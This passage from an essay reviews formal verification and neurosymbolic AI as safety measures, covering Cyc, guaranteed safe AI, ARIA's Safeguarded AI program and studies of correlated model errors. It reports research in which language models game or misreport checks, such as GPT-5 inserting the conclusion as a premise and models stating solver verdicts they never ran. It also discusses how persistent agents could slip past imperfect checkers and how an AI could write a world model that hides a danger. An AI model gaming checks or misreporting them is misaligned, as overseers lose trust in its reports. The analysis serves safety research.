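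### A leave policy with "reasonable notice"

All of these repairs work only if a correct formula exists. Suppose an employee handbook allows unpaid leave if the employee gives "reasonable notice". On Tuesday, an employee asks whether they can take Friday off, and the chatbot says yes. The three days' notice is easy to translate into logic, but the verdict on the chatbot's answer depends on how the company formalized "reasonable notice".

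| Formal version | Verdict on the chatbot's "yes" |
|---|---|
| Leave is allowed exactly when notice is at least 14 days | Invalid |
| Leave is allowed exactly when notice is at least 2 days | Valid |
| Leave is allowed exactly when notice is reasonable | Satisfiable |
| The same rule, but the translation adds the premise that this notice is reasonable | Valid |

The first two versions rely on numbers that are not in the handbook. The third follows the handbook's wording, but the solver cannot settle the question because it cannot determine whether three days is reasonable. In the fourth, the language model has already decided the only difficult point, so the solver's proof adds nothing.

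*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that two different formulas can both be faithful to the same sentence. This ambiguity is milder than that of "reasonable notice", for which no fixed number is faithful, because what is reasonable depends on the job, the season and the reason for the leave. For example, an employee whose father died overnight may have given reasonable notice by calling an hour before work.

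Acar and Goldweber (2026) offer a partial solution in *Safe Autoformalization*. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them from strictest to loosest. The first search starts with the strictest formula and moves to the next looser one as long as a language model judges that the additional cases it allows would still meet the requirement. A second search starts with the loosest formula and finds the strictest one that the requirement definitely implies. Cases that the second result allows but the first does not remain open.

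For the handbook, the company might agree that 30 days' notice is always reasonable and that a request made after the day off is not notice. The checker could then confirm leave in the first case, reject it in the second and send the request for Friday to a manager. This avoids false precision, but most real requests would probably go to the manager.

Acar and Goldweber tested their method on 64 requirements for cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. In the other 20 cases, the most common formula was too weak 5 times, and the formula a language model picked as the most consistent was too weak twice. Their method never chose one that was too weak, although 2 of its choices were stricter than necessary. On a larger set of 152 statements, it chose at least 3 formulas that were too weak, and there may have been more, because people inspected only the cases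 that a language model had flagged.

A separate example from Acar and Goldweber shows why agreement between translations is weak evidence of correctness. The requirement was that every method of a web interface have logging enabled. Of the ten candidate formulas, four were equivalent to one another and accepted an interface with no methods. Three expressed a stricter rule that rejected such an interface, and the other three were looser than either. Choosing the most common formula would let an interface with no methods pass, but AWS treats an interface without logging as a violation. Automated Reasoning checks are stricter because they require all three translations to agree, but three models can still make the same translation error.

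The company, unlike a self-driving car's engineers, could also change the requirement to suit the checker. If the handbook required 14 days' notice, the solver could check every request exactly. But the company would then have to refuse the employee whose father had just died, unless the handbook included an exception.

### Valid answers that mislead

A correct translation and proof don't guarantee a helpful answer. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that people routinely infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. Suppose the handbook gives everyone 25 days of paid leave and the chatbot tells a new employee, "You get at least 10 days." The solver would return "Valid", but the employee would probably conclude that they have far fewer than 25.

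Chan and colleagues suggest having language models review the answers that the formal component approves, because these models tend to draw the same unsupported inferences as people. A language model might catch the misleading answer about leave, but its judgment would have no formal guarantee.

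## Attempts to formalize the open world: Cyc and guaranteed safe AI

The rules in the last three sections often failed on things nobody had formalized, such as a fuel truck on a taxiway or the meaning of "reasonable notice". An obvious response is to formalize more of the world. Cyc, a project that began in 1984, tried to write down all of common sense. Guaranteed safe AI, a research agenda from 2024, would describe only as much of the world as a given safety requirement needs.

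### Cyc's four decades of common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc at an American research consortium and continued it at a company, Cycorp, from 1995. He wanted computers to have the knowledge that people rarely state because everyone has it, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Staff wrote this knowledge as logical statements, called assertions, and a program called an inference engine derived their consequences.

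By 2002, Cyc had used $60 million and 600 person-years of work. It grew from about 1 million assertions in 1994 to 24.5 million in 2017, an average of about a million a year, and most of them were written by hand.

A single list of all common-sense knowledge would contain contradictions. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example that standing up and cheering shows approval at a football game but not in a lecture. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into local contexts, called microtheories. Each must be free of contradictions, but two of them may disagree. Cyc then has to work out which context applies, and Lenat and Marcus note that people usually leave part of the context unstated.

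Speed was also a problem because Cyc faced the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability that Floridi cites. Its logic has to distinguish "Every Swede has a king", where the king is the same for all, from "Every Swede has a mother", and to express what one government hopes another believes. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc nevertheless reasons in real time by using many specialized modules, each of which handles one kind of problem.

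Cyc's known uses were much narrower than its aim. The search engine Lycos used it until 2001 to work out which meaning of a word a user intended. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn doctors' questions about heart and chest surgery into database queries. Other versions looked for weaknesses in computer networks, stored facts about terrorist groups and played a confused classmate for sixth-grade math students to correct. In each case, the subject was limited enough for experts to say what knowledge the system needed.

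### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Suppose a program has stored the facts that a cup is on the table, the window is shut and the cat is asleep. Someone moves the cup to a shelf. The program's rule for moving objects implies that the cup is now on the shelf, but the rule doesn't mention the window or the cat, so in ordinary logic the program can't deduce that the window is still shut or the cat still asleep. A programmer could add a statement for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact could require nearly 100,000 such statements. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem.

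The usual remedy is a default rule that facts stay the same unless something is known to change them. This works in chess, where the rules list every effect of a move, but in a house, moving a cup also moves the coffee in it, and the noise may wake the cat. Facts can also stop being true without the program observing any change. Lenat and Marcus suggest attaching a probability to each fact that declines over time, so that someone who owned a house two years ago probably still does, with sharp drops at events such as a divorce.

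The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions under which a rule holds. Turning the key starts the car if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is charged, nobody has stuffed a potato into the exhaust pipe, and so on. Cyc treats almost every rule as true by default, so it infers that the car will start unless its knowledge base contains a reason why not, and it withdraws the conclusion if such a reason is added later.

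Nearly all everyday rules have this problem. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that every person has an older biological mother must have an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. Their examples of facts without exceptions are the spelling of a word, the sum of two integers and the rules of chess, though they add that chess gained a new rule in 2014.

The qualification problem explains why Cyc's staff always had more assertions to write, and why the system needed defaults, contexts and a way to weigh arguments for and against a conclusion. The frame problem explains why Cyc could not simply store its conclusions, since any of them might rest on a fact that had stopped being true. Cyc's slow inference came from its expressive logic rather than from either problem, and neither problem explains its reliance on manual work.

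Critics have focused on the manual work. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" because it needed endless data and could not develop on its own. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this may be partly because the system is closed. Cycorp did publish an extract with about 2 million facts, but most of these only sorted things into categories, and the company withdrew it in 2017. Outsiders therefore have difficulty judging how much of common sense the full collection covers.

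Defaults let Cyc draw conclusions about far more situations, but they make its rules weak constraints. Suppose the delivery robot from the first section used a default rule that an empty kitchen is safe to enter. If someone has left a pan of hot oil on the edge of the counter and the robot hasn't detected it, the engine will apply the rule correctly but reach a false conclusion. New information can overturn almost anything Cyc concludes, unlike a proof that a chess move is legal. Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy AI to revise its answers and, in critical applications, to tell people when it has done so. Such revisions are useful when a system gives advice, but they come too late if the robot has already knocked over the pan.

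### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's output. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI cannot act on the world until the verifier approves the output. A shield is a small example of this design, in which the shield's abstraction is the world model.

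Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models that people wrote | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
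| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be valid simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal rules whose terms a neural network interprets | Automated attacks based on inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
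| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where problems seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

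Only the top three levels of verifier give strong guarantees. The ranking assumes that each option succeeds, and this assumption matters most at level 4 of the specification. A driving rule about "pedestrians" belongs at that level if a neural network decides what counts as a pedestrian. The rule ranks above a handwritten rule about limited properties, but a reasoning shortcut could make it far less safe in practice.

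A system can also mix levels. Engineers might have a very rigorous model of a car's sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

### A guaranteed translation from C to Rust

Among other applications, Dalrymple and colleagues propose translating software between programming languages, such as from C to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Suppose a program contains a function that averages two whole numbers by adding them and dividing by two.

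1. The world model states which inputs the function can receive, say two numbers between 0 and 1 billion, and what an attacker can do.
2. The specification requires the Rust version to return the same answer as the C version for every permitted input, and to contain none of a list of security flaws.
3. A language model writes the Rust version.
4. The verifier looks for a proof. There are about 10^18 permitted pairs of numbers, too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. One step is that the sum never exceeds 2 billion and therefore fits into the 32 bits that the program sets aside for it.

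If the verifier finds no proof, the language model tries again.

The guarantee still depends on the world model. If another part of the program passes the function two numbers of 2 billion each, their sum no longer fits, and under a common Rust setting the function returns about minus 147 million. But engineers can make the model's assumption true by adding a check that rejects any number above 1 billion, whereas the designer of a safe-distance rule cannot control how hard other drivers brake.

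Fidelity is a harder problem, because a translation that exactly matches the old program also copies its mistakes. A payroll program that miscalculated overtime in C would do the same in Rust. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the specification may be partial, and that equivalence is harder to define when the two programs are structured very differently.

### What a general assistant would need

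For a chatbot, Dalrymple and colleagues ask how one could formalize the requirement that it never give harmful advice. They sketch a definition of harm that uses a causal model, a set of equations describing how some events determine others. Each possible outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model also contains a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An action *x* that leads to an outcome *o* causes harm if

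- the utility of *o* is below the default, and
- some other action *x′* would have led to a different outcome with a higher utility than *o*.

Suppose someone with back pain asks an assistant what to do. Their utility would be 0.5 with no advice, 0.6 with the mediocre exercises the assistant suggests, and 0.9 with a competent doctor's advice. The assistant did no harm if the default is the result of no advice, because 0.6 is above 0.5, but it did harm if the default is the result of competent advice, because 0.6 is below 0.9.

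The definition is exact, but it leaves the choice of default to whoever writes the model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. By that standard the exercises are harmless, but so is an assistant that stays silent when a user describes the symptoms of a stroke.

The utilities raise similar questions. Lenat and Marcus mention a doctor who snaps a dislocated shoulder back into place. The treatment may count as harm if the model measures the outcome a minute later, but not if it measures the outcome a month later. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

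The world model would also have to predict what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest a cautious model that allows a set of possible behaviors and requires the specification to hold for all of them. If the set contains everything a person could do, the verifier cannot approve an explanation of how to sharpen a kitchen knife, because someone might use the knife to attack a neighbor. If the set leaves out attacks, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Assuming a maximum braking force in the safe-distance rule involves the same choice, but physics limits how hard a car can brake, and nothing comparable limits what people do with advice.

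Engineers could avoid predicting consequences by requiring that the assistant never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. They could also measure a substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. However, a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, an assistant could reduce complaints by persuading users not to complain.

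*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the agenda, accepts that it is not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. The defense proposes the agenda for AI systems that might manipulate the people who talk to them. In a comment, a reader asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. Limiting such systems to tasks with checkable answers would avoid this question, but the reader asked how much economically valuable work would remain.

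### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, are much more optimistic. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that checking a proof takes little computation. They want AI to write software that comes with a proof of its compliance, and they want hardware that can run only such software. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

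Tegmark describes a small demonstration in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network had learned to add numbers, and researchers used an automated method to extract its algorithm as a Python program. They then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition already has an exact specification, so the demonstration does not address how to specify safety.

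Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specification with help from AI. In 2023, they considered writing the code and proving it correct to be the two really hard steps. AI systems have since become very good at proofs, as the results in Lean show, but mistakes in formal statements are still common. Tegmark and Omohundro also advise starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct".

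### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that these proposals underestimate the physical world, starting from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

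Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as everything in it is true. For example, a model that contains only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a machine's temperature is enough to prove that a part which melts at 80 degrees will not melt, provided the limit is correct.

The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Dickson argues that proving a virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, the most advanced simulation of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing, since mapping just a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

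The defense proposes a much narrower check. Software would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and would approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. For the sake of caution, this would also block some useful gene therapies. But the rule covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned that someone could insert the DNA directly into a human cell with gene-editing tools. A virus that destroyed wheat would also pass the check.

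Even the narrow check may not be possible yet. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defense acknowledges that its wider plan, which adds a database of antibodies and constant monitoring for new threats, is too hard for current technology.

Dickson also says advocates promise a failure rate of zero. That is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven limit on the probability of failure. That limit can include uncertainty about the world model, which accumulates with each step like the risks for the plane on the taxiway. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 at each step, a proof of safety in the model guarantees safety in the real world with a probability of about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for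 10,000. The guarantee also depends on knowing the model's error rate, which is hard to estimate when the errors come from unforeseen events.

Guarantees that cover only a short period can still be useful if the system has a safe fallback. In one design, an advanced AI controls a machine only while a simpler backup controller could still return it to a safe state, so verification needs to cover only a couple of steps ahead. A power grid might have such a fallback, but a chatbot cannot undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

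The defense also recommends monitoring, so that the backup takes over when observations stop matching the model. A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the hope for useful cautious models "risible" and argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits the world, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits.

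In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable. Another commenter agreed that a program can carry a proof about its own behavior, but asked how it could prove that its ordinary requests would never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The proof would need a description of every system the program might affect. Omohundro then described the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. This goal sets precise requirements for particular systems, such as that a device never reveal its encryption keys, instead of requiring that an AI never cause harm anywhere.

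### Letting AI write the models

Cyc's staff wrote assertions by hand, and AI could now do much of that work. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects it to help with models and specifications only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. The defense predicts useful help much sooner. It proposes AI assistants that suggest parts of a model to human experts and look for surprising consequences of a draft specification. People would still audit the result, because an AI that made a mistake or had aims of its own could write a model in which a dangerous action looked safe.

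The experiments with company policies partly support each view. Language models drafted most of LeanGuard's and NOMOS's rules, but many drafts were unusable or reversed the policy's meaning. Those policies were only a few pages of rules for a handful of tools, and auditing a model of the economy or the human body would be far harder.

AI could also learn a model directly from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their environment while building a simplified symbolic model of it for the verifier. Researchers can already measure the error of such simplifications in some settings, but the full proposal has not yet been implemented.

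Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behavior faces theoretical as well as practical limits. One of Young's results is that even a simplified form of checking a system's own meaning is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This need not stop engineers, since the basic problem that solvers for logical formulas handle is also NP-complete, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that chip designers were routinely using these solvers by 2000.

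Dickson's last objection is that a proof doesn't show that the machine in front of a buyer is the one the proof describes. The buyer's machine could have a hidden backdoor or a faulty transistor. The cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware suggested in the defense would make substitution harder but would require trust in whoever built the hardware.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

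The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs ambitious research. The program, whose first director was Dalrymple, has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a verified "gatekeeper" checked its output. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

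The plan has changed a great deal. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes an £18 million award meant for a nonprofit to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA canceled it in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the required abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for modeling and proof.

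ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service. This made sense only if companies might keep the riskiest models from the public, and ARIA concluded that they would not. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

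ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that world models of physical systems failed. But the program will now test the idea mainly on software, where the world model is easiest to write. Earlier work on software is encouraging. In a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, verified software running on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a similar demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

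The work on physical systems is still preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies to develop and test AI tools. In cybersecurity, ARIA invited teams in 2026 to build verified components or to attack them. By August it was reviewing applications in quarterly batches and expected to fund only a few.

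Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to focus on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the program develops tools for auditing them. Ammann also hopes to extend the methods to models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, but says that this may mean checking the models for consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency could show that the parts of a climate model agree with one another, but not that the model predicts the climate correctly.

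## Neurosymbolic AI as a safety hedge at general capability

A funder who doubts that anyone can formalize enough of the world could still pay for neurosymbolic AI as a hedge. Large neural networks learn in similar ways from similar data, so they may fail in the same situations. Funding another large neural network may therefore add little protection, while a system built differently might keep working when the others fail.

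### Who makes the argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known advocate of hybrids. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he writes that society could spend another trillion dollars on large language models or a trillion on new hybrid approaches, and implies that he would choose the hybrids, whereas a hedge would fund both. Scientific American reports that many other researchers welcome hybrids as an escape from an unhealthy monopoly of neural networks in AI research, which is closer to a hedge.

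Most claims for hybrids concern reliability, meaning that a system does its task correctly. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that neural networks can predict outcomes that violate constraints and that they do worse when conditions differ from their training. They find it hard to imagine a rigorous remedy that is not neurosymbolic. They also warn that hybrids are no "magic solution for trustworthiness", because formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

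Marcus made a stronger claim in *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* (June 2025). He argued that alignment is hopeless unless AI systems can follow rules, since a system that cannot follow the rules of chess will not obey laws meant to protect people. His evidence was that reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, struggled to follow the rules of chess even though they could explain them.

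Several people who replied thought that this did not address most of the safety problem. One was more worried about a system that can follow rules but has no motivation to follow moral ones. Another pointed out that nobody can write rules that capture what people want well enough that following them would make any mind safe. Chess is also an easy case, because AlphaZero's mask already guarantees legal moves. And reliability can make a system more dangerous, since a better planner helps it reach harmful goals as well as useful ones.

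### Whether neural systems fail together

Neurosymbolic AI is a useful safety hedge only if hybrid systems are capable enough for people to use and keep working when purely neural systems fail.

There is good evidence that neural systems tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and suggests that switching to another kind of neural network, such as Mamba,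 may not add enough variety.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The researchers convert such a figure into an equivalent number of independent judges:

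n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three judges from three companies therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because every competent judge is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong.

A company that uses one neural network to guard another should therefore expect less protection than it would get if the two failed independently. But these studies did not test whether hybrids fail on different questions from neural networks, and a hybrid that contains a language model may share that model's errors.

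### How much risk a checker removes

A simple formula shows what a symbolic checker can add to a neural system:

r = p × (1 − c × e)

Here p is the share of the neural part's actions that are harmful errors, c is the share of those errors that the formal rules cover, and e is the chance that the checker catches a covered error. The result, r, is the rate of harmful errors that remains. The table assumes that p is 1%.

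| Situation | c | e | Remaining rate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete rules, perfect checker | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Almost complete rules, checker misses one in ten | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.11% |
| Rules for 23 of 88 requirements, perfect checker | 0.26 | 1 | 0.74% |
| Rules for 23 of 88 requirements, checker misses one in ten | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.76% |

A perfect checker removes 99% of harmful errors when the rules are almost complete, but only about a quarter of them with the coverage that researchers achieved for the hospital assistant. In the hospital case, raising enforcement (e) from 0.9 to 1 lowers the rate of harmful errors only from 0.76% to 0.74%. Wider coverage (c) would help much more, and guaranteed safe AI is in effect an attempt to bring c close to 1 outside closed domains.

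However, 23 out of 88 is a share of requirements, while c is a share of harmful errors. Counting rules also ignores how much harm each one prevents. Suppose the hospital's assistant makes 100 errors, of which 10 are wrong drug orders and 90 are lapses in tone, and each wrong order does 100 times as much harm as a lapse. Rules that stop only the wrong orders would catch 10% of the errors but prevent about 92% of the harm. Conversely, if the worst harm comes from misleading diagnoses, rules about database records could cover most of the policy but prevent very little harm.

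The formula also leaves out harm the checker itself causes, such as by blocking an urgent drug order. And it holds p constant, but a hospital that trusts the checker might let the assistant do riskier work.

Repeated attempts can weaken the protection further. If a checker has an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. AlphaGeometry can safely test 200,000 suggestions because its engine derives every step itself, but a persistent agent has many chances to get past a checker that sometimes makes mistakes.

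### When one model proposes and translates

The value of e depends partly on who translates the rules. Suppose a language model runs a shop's customer service and also turns the refund policy into formal rules. If it misinterprets the policy, it may propose a forbidden refund and also write a rule that permits it. The checker would then approve the refund even if its logic had no faults.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that the model is wrong 8% of the time when it proposes an action and 8% of the time when it translates the relevant rule, and that a wrong translation always lets the bad action through. If the two kinds of error are independent, the checker catches 92% of bad actions. If they have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the translation is wrong when the proposal is wrong rises to

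0.08 + ρ × 0.92

With the judges' correlation of 0.56, this is about 60%, so e falls from 0.92 to 0.40. Even if the rules cover everything, the remaining error rate then rises from 0.6% to 4.8%. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the correlation between proposing and translating may be quite different from the correlation between judges.

The problem also occurs in working software. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, examined a restaurant's payment system that developers had audited with an emulator, a program that imitates the equipment the code connects to. The audit could not reveal one fault because the code and the emulator contained the same misreading. Dubray calls this a "correlated-oracle failure".

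A translator can copy a proposal's mistakes even if it did not write the proposal. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty programs with their written requirements and asked each model for formal specifications, without revealing that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject the program, but the models produced one for only about a quarter of the programs. Across the three models, the verifier accepted a faulty program 185 times. In 111 of those cases, the specification had copied the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose it.

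These 185 approvals were only 11% of the specifications that the verifier could read. That is weak evidence that e is near 0.9, because the verifier also rejected 69% of the readable specifications for correct programs, and a checker that rejects most specifications will catch most errors. Human programmers wrote the faulty code, so the study measured the effect of seeing a proposal, not the effect of one model doing both jobs.

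In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had the same model translate logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. A model could have cheated by inventing a premise to make the proof work, but the researchers found no systematic cheating, even when the instructions encouraged it. The models usually reported failure instead.

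Separating translation from proof did not remove the errors. When the researchers locked the translation before the proof began, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of these the new premise was the conclusion itself. A simple comparison with the locked translation exposed the change. DeepSeek-R1 did not change the translation, but some of its translations were already wrong, which was harder to detect. In one problem it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model that reviewed the work missed the mistake.

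In other cases, the checker never runs. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that language models sometimes report a solver's verdict without running it. For those answers, e is zero. Developers can prevent this by having ordinary software call the solver and read its output.

Keeping the translator's errors independent takes more work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared a coding agent's own tests with those of a verifier that had not seen the agent's work. The verifier's tests caught more of the 46 planted faults. Using a model from another company as the verifier did not improve detection, which fits the evidence that models from different companies share many errors.

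Other designs control what information each component receives. In *claimcheck* (2026), one model translates a formal specification into plain English without access to the original requirement, so it cannot read the intended meaning into a faulty formula. The tool then compares the translation with the requirement. *FOL-Proof* (2026) relies less on a second model. A deterministic program derives formulas from a linguistic analysis of the sentence, and a solver tests whether the language model's translation is equivalent to them. The program can also be wrong, but it should be less likely to be wrong about the same sentences as the language model.

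*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) helps predict which hybrids have this problem. It argues that an output inherits the limits of every trained component on the path that produces it, but not of components outside that path. The validity of AlphaGeometry's proofs does not depend on its network, whereas a chatbot checker's verdict depends on the network that translates the answer. LeanGuard is an intermediate case because a model drafted its rules but people corrected them before use, so the model's misreadings matter only where the reviewers missed them.

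### Whether hybrids are capable enough

If a hybrid performs much worse than a neural system, companies will use the neural system and the hedge will protect nobody. The comparison can change quickly, as it did at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 reached the silver-medal standard with formal proofs, after experts had translated the problems into formal language. In 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, so they needed neither translators nor a formal proof checker.

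Many researchers would have expected this from the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument in a 2019 essay that general methods that use more and more computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. Sutton said in a *Nature* article, republished by Scientific American, that the lesson still applies and that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is "probably a mistake".

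By 2026, however, general models had also become excellent at formal proof. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested the bitter lesson with a simple loop. A language model edits a Lean file, reads Lean's errors and tries again until a validator accepts the proof or the money runs out. Nobody tells the model how to divide the problem or organize the search. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the loop proved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad from statements that people had already formalized.

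The loop also did well against systems with elaborate designs, such as Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of smaller claims and assigns agents to prove them. Using the same language model as the loop, Goedel-Architect solved 597 of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, at an estimated $1.47 per problem. It had up to four attempts at each problem and started from proofs in ordinary language. The simple loop solved 598 in a single attempt, without those proofs, at $1.08 per problem.

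These results support Sutton's view of search methods, but they don't show that the symbolic part was a mistake. The loop still used Lean, and Moalla and colleagues found that an efficient connection to it largely determined how many problems a model solved and at what cost. As the models improved, people's ideas about how to find a proof became less useful, but the exact check on the finished proof remained valuable. The check's limits also remained. The loop "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, a proven theorem, because the formal statement lacked a condition.

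Hybrids with purpose-built planners can still outperform neural models on narrow tasks. Marcus cites a comparison by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University, who tested robots on a block-stacking version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best neural model. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models failed entirely. The hybrid also used far less energy. But a few exact rules define the puzzle completely, so this is another closed domain, and Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was purpose-built.

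ARC-AGI-2 is a broader test, in which a system sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Every task has a different rule, so programmers cannot supply the rules in advance. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks for $0.000035 per task. AlexNot combined with a leading neural system scored 31.53% on a separate set of tasks in a competition.

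The price is remarkable, and the result shows that symbolic search can handle some unfamiliar problems. But most people can solve most of these tasks, so AlexNot is far from general capability. Each task also has one exact answer, unlike many open-world tasks.

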